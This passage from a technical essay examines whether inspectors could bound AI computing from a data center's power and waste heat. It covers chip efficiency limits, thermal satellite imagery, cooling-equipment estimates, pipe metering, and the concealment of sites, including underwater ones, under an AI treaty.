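| H100 (700 W) | 1.4 | 2.8 | no such mode |
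| Rubin (2,300 W) | 1.7 | 7.6 | 15 |
| CMOS ceiling | 290 | 1,200 | 4,700 |
| Ceiling divided by Rubin | 170 | 150 | 310 |

Rubin is only about 23 percent more efficient than the H100, released four years earlier, when both use 16-bit floating-point numbers, but 2.7 times as efficient when both use 8-bit ones. Moving from 8-bit numbers on the H100 to 4-bit numbers on Rubin raises efficiency more than fivefold. Nvidia has evidently designed Rubin around the formats its customers now use, at the expense of others. For example, Rubin performs 250 trillion operations a second on 8-bit integers, about an eighth of the H100's rate.

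Rubin's wattage is somewhat uncertain. The benchmark notes in the data sheet assume 1,800 watts, and *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance*, from Tom's Hardware, describes an increase from 1,800 to 2,300. Rubin's efficiencies would be 28 percent higher at 1,800 watts than at 2,300.

It is harder to tell how far above the minimum Google's newest chips run. The training chip, the TPU 8t, reaches 12.6 × 10^15 4-bit operations a second, according to heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* (2026). For efficiency, ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* reports only Google's statement that the new family delivers twice the performance per watt of its predecessor, Ironwood. Google quotes Ironwood's peak rate for 8-bit numbers, so part of that doubling may come from the switch to 4-bit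 numbers.

Rubin's 4-bit figure comes to 66 femtojoules per operation. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the energy floor for CMOS higher than that, at around 100 femtojoules. Ho and colleagues, whom the review cites, estimate a much lower floor of 0.2 femtojoules for a 4-bit operation and about 3.4 for a 16-bit one. So chips are further from the floor than the review suggests, though it may well be right that progress is flattening.

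### How long the improvement could last

The best AI chips have become about 40 percent more energy-efficient each year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). At that pace, a 207-fold improvement would take about 16 years (ln 207 / ln 1.4). Chips would then reach the ceiling around 2038, counting from the H100's release in 2022. Given the uncertainty in the ceiling, it could take between 11 and 21 years.

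Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives the same 40 percent annual growth in efficiency, but also gives a doubling time of 2.7 years. These figures are inconsistent, because 40 percent annual growth would double efficiency about every two years. Doubling every 2.7 years requires only 29 percent annual growth, and at that rate the 207-fold improvement would take 21 years.

There is reason to expect the slower pace, or worse, because AI chips have already gone from 32-bit numbers to 8 or 4 bits, and Epoch AI thinks little or no room remains for narrower formats. Comparing the H100 and Rubin at 8 bits, which leaves out gains from narrower formats, gives growth of about 28 percent a year.

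The chip industry's own roadmap, which Ho and colleagues use for their pessimistic values, projects even less progress by 2037: 0.6 volts, no fall in capacitance, and transistors packed only slightly closer together. With these values, the wire formula gives an energy per wire only 1.7 times lower than today's. The rest of the 200-fold improvement would have to come from switching fewer transistors and wires per operation, or from advances beyond those in the roadmap.

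Efficiency gains across computing have slowed before. Operations per joule doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000, and every 2.7 years afterwards. Reaching the ceiling therefore looks likely to take longer than sixteen years. Slower gains would help a power cap hold AI back, because the computing available from each watt would grow less in the meantime.

### Chips that compute differently

Some hardware might not follow this curve, even though it still erases information. An analog chip can store each number of an AI model as the electrical conductance of a tiny component. When the chip applies a voltage to represent an input, the current through the component is the product of the two numbers, and currents that meet on a wire add up. Because the multiplication happens where the number is stored, the chip doesn't have to fetch it from memory. However, converting the currents back into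 digital numbers also uses energy. Optical chips do similar arithmetic with beams of light.

Most figures for such devices are goals. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) sets a target of 1 to 100 femtojoules per operation and describes it as 100 to 10,000 times below today's level. That comparison uses a high estimate for today's accelerators, 10 to 100 picojoules per operation. At peak speed, an H100 uses 1.4 picojoules for a 16-bit multiplication and addition together, and Rubin uses 0.13 picojoules for the 4-bit equivalent, which is close to the top of the target range. Real systems use more energy per operation than they would at peak speed because they spend time waiting for data, but a new device's advantage over the chips it would compete with is probably much smaller than the paper's factor of 100 to 10,000.

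Optical accelerators are also at an early stage. *Architecture, Simulation and Software Stack to Support Post-CMOS Accelerators* (2025) describes the ARCHYTAS research project, which is developing tools to simulate and benchmark optical and in-memory designs alongside ordinary processors.

Probabilistic chips, which some developers call thermodynamic computers, use the thermal noise that ordinary memory cells must resist. A probabilistic bit, or p-bit, flips randomly between 0 and 1, and an input signal sets how often it is 1. A network of p-bits that influence their neighbors tends toward low-energy combinations. Programmers can use such a network to search for good solutions to a problem or to draw the random samples that image generators need. In principle, p-bits could get random numbers directly from thermal noise, without the calculations a conventional chip needs to produce them.

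Researchers have shown that the basic component works. *Polymer-based probabilistic bits for thermodynamic computing* (2025) reports a plastic device whose resistance fluctuates and a simple circuit that turns those fluctuations into random bits with adjustable odds. But this was a single device, far from a computer that could run an AI model.

Chao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *First hardware demonstration of a continuous-state probabilistic computer with programmable energy-defined sampling*, built a complete machine on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. Its units take any value between two limits instead of just 0 or 1. In one test, it factored 4,891 into 67 and 73 about 33,000 times as fast as a conventional program that encoded the problem in binary. Most of that gain came from the new formulation, which alone made an ordinary processor about 3,000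 times as fast. Moving it to the FPGA added a factor of 11. The machine generated its random numbers digitally, and Chao and colleagues leave physical noise sources to future work. They measured time, so we can't tell from the result whether the machine would save any energy.

Energy comparisons for this hardware still depend on projections. *From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* (2026) compares a graphics chip, an FPGA and projected magnetic p-bits by how many random numbers each generates per joule. Generating random numbers is also only part of running a model. A large energy saving is physically possible, because a 4-bit operation at the CMOS ceiling uses far more energy than the Landauer limit, but the evidence doesn't yet justify planning on a particular factor.

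### What one watt stands for

To convert a site's measured heat into operations, an inspector must know which chips produced it. One megawatt of H100s performs at most 2.8 × 10^18 8-bit operations a second, and one megawatt of Rubins at most 7.6 × 10^18. The inspector must also know the number format, because the same megawatt of Rubins performs 1.7 × 10^18 operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 15 × 10^18 with 4-bit ones, a ninefold difference.

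Operators can also change a chip's efficiency after installing it. Nvidia offers one power setting for maximum speed and another, with a lower power limit, for the most work per watt. It warns that rated wattage is a planning figure and doesn't predict how much power a real workload draws. Nvidia says that using software to shift power between racks, tuning workloads and designing the facility for 45 °C coolant can together let a site run up to 40 percent more chips on the same power.

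As a result, a site's power budget and its list of chips can lead to conflicting estimates of its computing power. Nvidia describes a 100 MW site with 40,000 Rubin chips and a combined peak of 7 × 10^20 8-bit operations a second. The chips would fill about 556 racks, which Nvidia rates at 227 kilowatts each on the fastest setting, so they would draw 126 MW before any cooling. The site therefore can't run all its racks at their full rating at once, and an inspector who multiplied the number of chips by their peak rate would probably overestimate its computing power. An inspector who used the power reading and assumed the site had last year's chips would underestimate it, since a 100 MW site full of Blackwell-generation servers has a peak of only about 1.7 × 10^20 operations a second.

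Any upper limit on the computing that a given amount of power allows will go out of date as efficiency improves. At the efficiency Nvidia gives for its Rubin site, a site using 1 MW, including cooling, would perform 10^26 8-bit operations in about 165 days, compared with 470 days at the efficiency of the Abilene site. If chips reached the efficiency limit estimated by Ho and colleagues, 1 MW of chips could do it in a day.

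## Can a data center's heat be seen and measured from outside?

Thermal cameras on satellites and drones can show which parts of a data center are warm, but they don't measure how much heat it gives off. The best outside estimates come from ordinary photographs. Analysts count the cooling fans and calculate how much heat the site could remove, which may be well above what it is currently removing. To get an accurate measurement, an inspector has to go inside and put instruments on the cooling pipes.

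### How the heat gets out

The simplest cooling equipment is a dry cooler, a large radiator with fans. Warm water from the building flows through its tubes, and the fans blow outside air across them. An air-cooled chiller looks much the same from above, but its compressor makes the coils hotter than the water from the building. It therefore still works on days when the air is too warm for a dry cooler. Either way, nearly all the heat leaves as warm air. To remove 100 MW with air that warms by 10 °C, the fans have to move about ten metric tons of air a second.

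A cooling tower needs less air because it evaporates part of the water. Evaporating one kilogram takes about 2.45 million joules, so a site could in principle remove 100 MW of heat by evaporating 41 liters a second. The vapor holds that energy until it condenses, perhaps kilometers downwind. Before then, the air around it may be hardly warmer than usual.

A site beside a river or the sea can also pump cold water through a heat exchanger and return it warmer. Removing 100 MW of heat takes about 2.4 metric tons of water a second if the water warms by 10 °C. The warm water tends to float, so it shows up in a thermal image near the outlet, but it soon mixes and cools.

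### What a thermal camera records

Every surface gives off infrared radiation, and a hotter surface gives off more. A thermal camera measures this radiation, and software converts it into a temperature. The camera picks up almost nothing from the warm air above the fans, because air is nearly transparent at the wavelengths it uses, which is also why a satellite can detect the ground. The camera can't measure what is under a roof either. Despite its title, The National's *Heat-tracking satellite can see inside conflict zone buildings* (2026) describes a camera that records how warm the outside of a building is, and analysts infer the activity inside from that.

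Surface temperature is only weakly related to total heat. If a 100 MW data center had ten hectares of flat roof, and the roof were 10 °C warmer than the surrounding ground on a 27 °C night, each square meter would radiate about 64 watts more than it would at 27 °C, because radiation rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature. The whole roof would radiate an extra 6.4 MW. Nearly all the rest of the heat would leave in the air, where a thermal camera wouldn't detect it. With good insulation, the roof might be no warmer than a warehouse's, however much power the computers were using.

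Sunlight also interferes with daytime measurements. Full sunlight delivers about 1,000 watts per square meter, so the same roof receives about 100 MW at midday, as much as the whole data center draws. The roof's color determines how much of that it absorbs.

Wind cools surfaces without changing how much heat they give off. A panel that sheds 200 watts per square meter would be roughly 20 °C warmer than the air on a still night but only about 7 °C warmer in a strong breeze. Evaporation makes surface temperature an even less reliable measure of heat output. On a dry day the water in a cooling tower can be colder than the air, and a tower that removes 30 MW may look no warmer than the parking lot. Bare metal emits little infrared and reflects the cold sky, so a hot steel duct can look cool unless the analyst corrects for the material.

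Images taken at night avoid the effect of the sun's heat, and ground and air temperatures also follow each other more closely then, according to *Partial recovery of meter-scale surface weather* (2026). An analyst would still need to know the wind, the humidity and the type of cooling equipment before making a rough estimate of the data center's power use.

### Do data centers warm the land around them?

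If a data center heated the countryside for kilometers around, outsiders could use free satellite data to tell when it started up. Marinoni, Lio’ and colleagues (2026) reported such warming in *The data heat island effect*. They used surface temperatures from 2004 to 2024 on a 500-meter grid to study data centers outside dense cities. For each site, they compared the month it opened with the average of the months or years before. The land was 2.07 °C warmer on average, with a range of 0.3 to 9.1 °C, and they found a 1 °C rise as far as 4.5 kilometers away.

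This warming would take an implausibly large amount of heat. The land within 4.5 kilometers of a point covers about 64 square kilometers, and warming it by 1 °C makes it radiate close to 400 MW more. Only the very largest data centers draw that much power, and most of the more than 11,000 sites on the list Marinoni and colleagues used must be far smaller.

A later study led by Jiawei Jing of the Makuhari Development Corporation found almost none of this warming. According to Harper (2026), in *New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres*, Jing's team compared 13 years of thermal images of 12 data centers near Tokyo with images of control sites. The data center sites became 1.8 to 2.2 °C cooler by day after the centers opened, because the roofs reflected more sunlight than the fields they had replaced. At night the temperature directly over the buildings hardly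 changed, and the warming across clusters stayed below 0.3 °C. The team calculated that the regional warming claimed earlier would require 6 to 43 times as much heat as the facilities can release.

Jing's team also checked sites in dry and continental climates. The ground there did get warmer at night, but the warming began during construction, before any servers were running, so Marinoni and colleagues probably measured the effect of building on open land. Jing's team did find that in dry climates the air could warm by up to 1 °C within a few hundred meters of large exhaust vents. An inspector with a thermometer might notice that warming, but a satellite with 500-meter pixels would not.

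### From 100-meter pixels to 3.5 meters

Finer images let an analyst look at the cooling equipment itself. The American Landsat satellites record surface temperature at 100 meters per pixel and return every 16 days, according to *HeatMat* (2026), a study that simulates the temperature of city surfaces. A large cooling-tower fan, 5.5 meters across, fills about 0.25% of a pixel's 10,000 square meters. Even if the fan were 20 °C hotter than everything around it, the pixel's average would rise by only 0.05 °C.

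The British company SatVu sells images with 3.5-meter pixels, each covering about 12 square meters. More than 800 of them fit into one Landsat pixel, and the same fan fills about two SatVu pixels. SatVu's chief executive, Anthony Baker, told The National that his company can see a vehicle, while the operators of the public cameras can see a building.

In December 2025, SatVu (2025) released a thermal image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. Bitcoin mines are data centers that run specialized chips, and they have the same energy balance as AI sites. The image shows separate warm spots at the chillers, transformers and electrical yards. According to SatVu, the image shows which parts of the site were running, and a series of such images could show whether new sections were starting up on schedule.

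The release gives no temperatures or estimate of power, and SatVu didn't name the mine. The Space.com article *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* notes that Rockdale is home to Riot Platforms' mine, which uses 700 MW. If that was the site, SatVu could have tested its images against a known load, which would have been much more useful than the picture. SatVu described the activity as near-real-time, but the article concludes that the image most likely dates from 2023. ESA reports that HotSat-1, the company's only thermal satellite at the time, launched in June of that year and stopped working in December.

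A replacement, HotSat-2, has been in orbit since March 2026 and began commercial operations in June, according to SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026). SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) presents early images of three energy sites, including a Cuban refinery that the company photographed two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude. High-resolution thermal images are good for telling whether a plant is running. The World Meteorological Organization lists the satellite as crossing the equator northward at noon local time, so it crosses southward around midnight, when the sun can't interfere.

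A thermal image captures one moment, but a data center's load varies. SatVu hopes to have ten satellites that could together pass over a site up to 20 times a day, according to Payload's *SatVu positions thermal imaging as the missing EO layer*. That many images could show how a site's heat output changes over a day, though SatVu would still have to calibrate them against sites with known power use before it could estimate the site's power in megawatts.

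### The turbines in Memphis

Thermal images have already disproved a claim about how many turbines an AI data center was running. xAI, now SpaceXAI, opened its first Colossus data center in Memphis in 2024 and brought in gas turbines to power it. Aerial photographs from March 2025 showed 35 turbines, according to the civil rights organization NAACP, but couldn't show how many were on. Local officials said that xAI was using only 15.

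The Southern Environmental Law Center (2025), a legal group that opposed the turbines, then obtained thermal images that showed nearly all 35 running. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, cites the Guardian's count of 33 turbines giving off heat, whereas the Memphis mayor said 15 were in use. The county permitted 15 turbines in July. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* counted 12 in a satellite photograph from October.

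Something similar happened across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI had 27 turbines to power Colossus 2. In January 2026 reporters flew a thermal drone over the plant, and Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* describes 15 turbines running without permits. Public records showed that xAI had used 18 of the 27 since November. The drone may have missed some turbines because they were off that day, so a single flight shows only the minimum number in use.

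Heat from turbines is much easier to detect than heat from computers because turbine exhaust is hundreds of degrees hot and comes out of a few metal stacks. In Memphis, the images only had to show whether each turbine was on. They did not show the load on each turbine or what the computers were doing with the electricity.

On-site gas turbines also add their own waste heat. A turbine that converts 35 percent of its fuel's energy into electricity has to burn 286 MW of gas to deliver 100 MW. Most of the other 186 MW leaves through the exhaust, and the computers and their cooling turn the 100 MW into heat as well. Attributing all of the site's heat to the computers would give an estimate of its electricity use almost three times the actual figure.

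Exhaust gases offer another way to track a data center that has its own power plant. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) used TEMPO, a NASA instrument that measures air pollution hourly over the contiguous United States, to monitor the plant that powers Colossus 2. The emissions rose as the plant started up and reached levels far above what its permit would suggest. But they are a poor measure of power, because filters can reduce them without reducing the electricity generated. Willison mentions filters that cut nitrogen oxides from 9 parts per million to 2.

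### Counting fans

Epoch AI estimates a data center's power from its cooling equipment, without measuring any temperatures. It can do this because a site can't run for long unless that equipment can remove the heat, and most of the equipment is outdoors. "If you want to estimate power, cooling is pretty useful," Epoch researcher Jean-Stanislas Denain told 404 Media in *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

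The analysts start with satellite or aerial photographs, preferably ones in which each pixel covers 30 centimeters or less. They look for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation to confirm that a building is a data center and not a warehouse. They then identify the type of cooling. Cooling towers have a few large fans, while air-cooled chillers are long boxes with many small ones. Each chiller at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 24 fans.

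Next they count the units and the fans and measure the fans' diameter and the floor space of each unit. Epoch AI has collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted formulas (a regression) that predict a unit's cooling capacity from such features. For an air-cooled chiller the formula uses the number of fans, and cooling towers have a formula of their own. The rest is arithmetic:

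IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling units must also remove. Peak PUE is the PUE at full capacity. It is usually a little higher than the average PUE because cooling takes more power on hot days. When Epoch AI lacks better information, it assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others.

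A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, shows how this works. It has seven cooling towers with two fans each, and every fan is 5.5 meters across. The formula gives a total capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. Epoch AI checked this against a permit document, which states a nominal flow of 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By industry convention, 3 gallons a minute equal one cooling-tower ton, or 4,396 watts, so

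144,480 / 3 × 4,396 watts = 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than one percent, but the convention assumes that the water cools by 5.6 °C in the tower. If it cooled by 8 °C, the same flow would carry 305 MW. The permit therefore confirms Epoch AI's estimate of the equipment's size, but not how much heat the towers remove in practice.

Epoch AI places a data center's cooling capacity between its IT power and its total facility power. With a peak PUE of 1.2, the building could therefore support between 175 and 210 MW of computers.

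### How far off the estimates are

Epoch AI has found the actual cooling capacity of two sites, and its model's estimates nearly matched both. Compared with other reference figures, such as the power implied by a known number of chips, the estimates ranged from 77 to 118 percent of the reference. These results slightly overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI adjusted the model after comparing it with the same reference data. The largest error was higher before that adjustment.

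For a new site, Epoch AI's stated margin of error, a factor of 1.4, is a better guide. If the estimate is 100 MW, there is a four-in-five chance that the true figure is between 71 and 140 MW. In principle the error could reach a factor of two, because the heat a cooling unit removes depends on its operating conditions, including fan speed.

Other evidence can narrow the range. For Abilene, Epoch AI had six sources, some direct reports of the site's power and others based on its cooling equipment or chips. They gave between 139 and 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147. An estimate from the chips is more reliable than one from the fans, but the number of chips is harder to find.

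The method fails when analysts misidentify the equipment. Epoch AI first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was implausible for a building of that size. Water vapor carries away most of the heat from an evaporative tower, so each fan removes several times as much heat as a similar fan blowing dry air. The formula for evaporative towers therefore gave far too high a figure.

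Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, so the model doesn't cover them, even though one such building can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each building. For now, the method has a gap at one of the largest owners of AI chips, even when Amazon isn't trying to hide anything.

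### Capacity and use

A photograph shows the same number of cooling fans whether the site is busy or idle. Operators buy enough cooling for the hottest day of the year, usually with some spare units, and may install all of it months before the last servers arrive. Fan counts are therefore more useful for rules about a site's capacity than for rules about its past activity. They could also replace measured heat in calculating an upper limit on a site's computing, but the calculation would need a generous margin, partly because the same equipment can remove more heat in cold weather.

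Thermal images could show some of what fan counts miss, and Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal drone footage to tell when a data center has started operating. But the number of warm units is a poor measure of load. A fan's power rises with roughly the cube of its speed, so running all the fans at half speed moves as much air as running half of them at full speed, with about a quarter of the electricity. An efficient operator will often keep every unit running at low speed, so a site at half load may have no idle units.

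In 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite photographs reveal little about how many chips a data center has, what type they are or how much power they use. The Federation of American Scientists tried to show what the photographs can be used for, with case studies of a construction site in the United Arab Emirates and of Colossus in Memphis.

The construction site is in Ajman, where Khazna announced a 100 MW data center with 20 halls of 5 MW each. Khazna said in October 2024 that it had broken ground, and a satellite image from the day before the announcement shows disturbed soil. In April 2025 it said that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna had first promised to start operations by the third quarter of 2025, but by April it expected to finish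 only an initial phase, and not until December 2026. An inspector could use images like these to establish early on that a site couldn't yet be computing anything, without measuring heat.

The Memphis study shows how rough the power estimates can be. Epoch AI's model gave about 200 to 500 MW based on Colossus's cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, compared with a published expectation of 300 MW. The substations were more informative. The local utility had said that one new substation would supply 150 MW, and the study inferred that another would supply about as much because it was about the same size in the photographs. This matched the utility's plan for a further 150 MW. The study is not a fully independent test of Epoch AI's method, because its author had helped build Epoch AI's database.

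### Measuring at the pipes

Inspectors inside the building could measure the heat directly. Most large AI sites collect it in loops of water, and the heat that a loop carries is

heat per second = water flow × heat capacity × temperature rise

The heat capacity of water is about 4,186 joules per kilogram for each degree. If the water returns from the servers 10 °C warmer than it went in, removing 10 MW takes

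10,000,000 / (4,186 × 10) ≈ 240 kilograms of water a second

or about 860 cubic meters an hour. An inspector could clamp an ultrasonic flow meter to the outside of the pipe and put one thermometer on the supply side and another on the return, without touching the computers or learning anything about the software.

Most of the difficulty is in measuring the temperature difference. If the two thermometers are each off by 0.1 °C in opposite directions, the error is 2 percent at a rise of 10 °C. If the operator pumps the water twice as fast, the rise falls to 5 °C and the error doubles to 4 percent. Antifreeze can also lower the liquid's heat capacity by several percent, so the inspector should take a sample.

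The reading also depends on where the instruments are. Suppose the servers give off 10 MW and the chillers use 2 MW of electricity to move that heat outdoors. The loop from the servers carries 10 MW, but the loop to the cooling towers carries 12 MW. Servers with liquid-cooled chips also release some heat into the room, and if a separate air system removes that heat, a meter on the main loop won't measure it.

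Some sites keep tanks of cold water for reserve cooling. A tank of 1,000 cubic meters that warms by 10 °C absorbs 10 MW for about 70 minutes, during which the outside coolers can be off while the servers run at full power. Averaging the measured heat over several days removes most of this effect.

Where a site uses evaporative cooling towers, an inspector can make a cruder estimate of its heat output from its water meter. Removing 10 MW of heat by evaporation alone takes about 350,000 liters of water a day. Operators also drain some water to keep salt from building up, so the inspector would have to subtract that amount. The inspector would also have to allow for the heat that leaves as warm air.

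An electricity meter is simpler and usually more accurate than any of these instruments, and an inspector who trusted it would have little reason to measure heat. Measuring heat is useful when the operator might have a second power supply that bypasses the meter. If a whole building's electricity meters show 10 MW for a week and its cooling loops carry 13 MW to the outside, at least 3 MW is coming from somewhere else.

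## Can the heat be hidden or faked?

Chips now on sale give off heat whenever they compute, but electric heaters can give off just as much without computing anything. Inspectors can therefore use a site's heat to set an upper limit on how much computing it did, but not to prove that it did any.

The upper limit is

operations ≤ heat given off (in joules) × operations per joule of the best chip the operator could have

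The upper limit on computing inferred from waste heat is too low if the operator's chips are more efficient than inspectors assume, and it leaves out any computing whose heat they haven't found. Adding heaters raises the limit, so it doesn't help an operator suspected of computing too much. Fake heat would matter more where an agreement requires a minimum amount of computing. The treaty regime that Koopmanschap and Barten take as their model would gather all AI chips into monitored buildings, but heat from a building doesn't prove that the chips are inside.

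### Hidden work at a declared site

The upper limit is easiest to use at a site that inspectors can already enter. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing the computing an operator declares with the most its chips could have done, as estimated from power meters and similar sensors. The operator declares which jobs the chips ran, and inspectors rerun some of them on computers that both sides trust. If the declared jobs account for the whole estimate, the chips had no capacity left for anything else. The method requires a good prediction of how much power a given job should use on a given cluster, which the paper lists among the unsolved problems.

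*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson et al., 2026) finds that power readings limit hidden computing much more tightly once inspectors can rerun the declared work. Without reruns, an operator could overstate the power that its declared jobs needed.

Power accounting has to be precise at a large site. Suppose a 100 MW site with Nvidia's Rubin chips declares that it only answers users' requests, and a rerun shows that this work needed 80 MW. At a third of peak speed, the other 20 MW could perform 10^26 8-bit operations, about as many as a recent frontier training run, in 25 days. A 2 percent error in the power reading could hide 2 MW, enough to perform the same number of operations in about eight months.

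### The smallest site a search can find

Before inspectors can measure anything, they have to know that a site exists. Koopmanschap and Barten estimated how well three methods of searching would work for sites of four sizes, assuming about one megawatt per 1,000 H100-equivalents. These are their ratings for sites that nobody is trying to hide:

| Method | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
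|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | works | works | fails | fails |
| Aircraft | works | works | works partly | fails |
| Electricity records | works | works partly | works partly | fails |

Satellites can detect sites down to around 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, because of their cooling equipment. A 10 MW site usually has large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers, which only pay for themselves above 5 to 10 MW, yet its computers fit into a building of about 2,000 square meters. A row of towers looks odd beside a building that small, because only 3 percent of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones.

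A 1 MW site can use air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital, hotel or supermarket. A 100 kW site fits into a 12-meter shipping container, and its cooling units resemble the packaged air conditioners on 43 percent of US commercial buildings. Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, and at an angle, which helps somewhat at 1 MW. But aircraft too can show only the outside of a building, and they need access to the country's airspace.

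The evidence for the 10 MW floor is thin. It comes largely from a classifier that the researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to identify data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed every one below. Only four were below, with capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Four misses are too few to establish where detection stops working, and the sample contained no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The share of data centers found also doesn't account for false alarms. In a country with millions of commercial buildings, one false alarm per thousand buildings would give inspectors thousands of places to visit.

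The detection floor is measured in megawatts because it depends on the size of the cooling equipment. With H100s, 10 MW supports roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. At the efficiency Nvidia gives for its Rubin site, the same 10 MW supports about 35,000. A site with 35,000 H100-equivalents, running at a third of its peak speed, would take around 50 days to perform 10^26 8-bit operations. As chips improve, more computing will fit into a building that satellites might miss.

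### What electricity records add

A data center draws a lot of power at a nearly constant rate, day and night. Most commercial buildings use much less at night, so a utility could search its records for customers with a high, flat load. But the search would also turn up many customers that aren't data centers.

At 10 MW, an AI site could be confused with an aluminum smelter, a chip factory, a paper mill, a chemical plant, a big hospital or another data center. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably too low because it misses many company-owned and Chinese sites. Cryptocurrency mines are especially easy to confuse with AI sites. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, or 75 MW on average.

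At 1 megawatt, a data center's load is also similar to those of cold-storage warehouses, hotels and telephone exchanges. At 100 kilowatts, millions of American customers have similar loads. Searching the records also requires the utility's help, and it misses any site that generates its own power.

Records and photographs work better together because each can reveal what the other misses. An electricity bill may be unusual for a building that looks like an ordinary warehouse, and photographs may show that a factory with a plausible bill has rooftop cooling equipment that doesn't suit a factory.

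### When a state is hiding the site

If the operator is trying to avoid detection, Koopmanschap and Barten lower all these ratings, judging each of the three methods only partly effective at 100,000 H100-equivalents and ineffective at the smaller sizes. They conclude that nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though a site near the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They describe this part of their analysis as under-investigated, and the ratings are judgments, since no one has published the results of a search for a hidden site.

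Counting chips also puts an approximate limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Epoch AI has counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. This limit is loose, because a cluster of a million H100s would draw about a gigawatt and be one of the largest in the world.

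The weakness of these searches affects the whole design of a treaty. Inspectors can watch each known chip and follow new chips from a few factories. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as a treaty tries to cover smaller amounts of computing, finding existing chips in unknown buildings will be the first task to become impossible. If inspectors can follow every new chip, however, they only need to search thoroughly once, when the agreement begins. Baker and colleagues consider satellite images one of the less robust supplements to their scheme. They would look for evidence of hidden sites from whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies.

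### On the seabed

An underwater data center has no fans or cooling towers to photograph, because the sea carries away its heat. Existing ones are small. Microsoft's Project Natick ran 864 servers on 240 kilowatts on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020. A partly submerged site near Shanghai, owned by the Chinese company Highlander, was running at 2.3 megawatts in May 2026.

In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) asked whether anyone would notice an underwater data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents. The chips alone would draw about 70 MW. The rest of the servers and the network would bring the total to about 150 MW, or perhaps 200 MW with newer and denser hardware. At 2 MW per steel capsule, the site would need 75 to 100 capsules spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed.

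Whether this heat shows at the surface depends mostly on the current. Every second, fresh water flows past the site and takes up the heat, so

temperature rise = heat per second / (heat capacity × current speed × width of the site × depth of water that mixes)

Teague and colleagues first looked for the slowest current that would keep the warming within natural variation. They chose assumptions that make detection easy: 200 MW of heat from a site only 100 meters wide, all of it staying within 10 meters of water. Even in the steadier parts of the ocean, surface temperature varies by 0.3 to 0.5 °C, so they set the limit at 0.3 °C. A cubic meter of seawater takes about 4 million joules to warm by one degree, which gives

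200,000,000 / (4,000,000 × 0.3 × 100 × 10) ≈ 0.17 meters a second

Coastal currents are usually much faster than that. In a current of half a meter a second, the same site would warm the water by only 0.1 °C.

In calm water, however, an analyst could plausibly notice the warming. For a lake or sheltered inlet, Teague and colleagues assumed that wind moves the water at half a centimeter a second. They also assumed conditions that make detection harder: 150 MW, a site 300 meters wide and mixing through the full 35 meters of depth. The surface would still warm by 0.68 °C. In summer, when often only the top 10 meters mix, it would warm by about 2.4 °C.

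The 0.3 °C limit applies better to a single image than to a long series, because a data center stays in one place while much of the natural variation comes and goes. Averaging 25 independent images would cut random variation of 0.3 to 0.5 °C to between 0.06 and 0.1 °C, so a steady 0.2 °C patch might become visible. Clouds would slow the collection of images, and river mouths and tides can also produce lasting warm patches. Still, heat may be a little more useful than the calculation suggests for checking a site that analysts already suspect.

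Today's satellites aren't well suited to the task. Landsat's 100-meter pixels are about as wide as the smallest version of the site. SatVu's HotSat-2 produces much sharper images, but Teague and colleagues point out that it lacks the two longer-wave infrared channels that oceanographers use to correct for water vapor. Satellites once tracked warm water from a South Korean nuclear plant for up to 100 kilometers, but that plant generates about 5,900 MW and releases the water at the surface from a single point.

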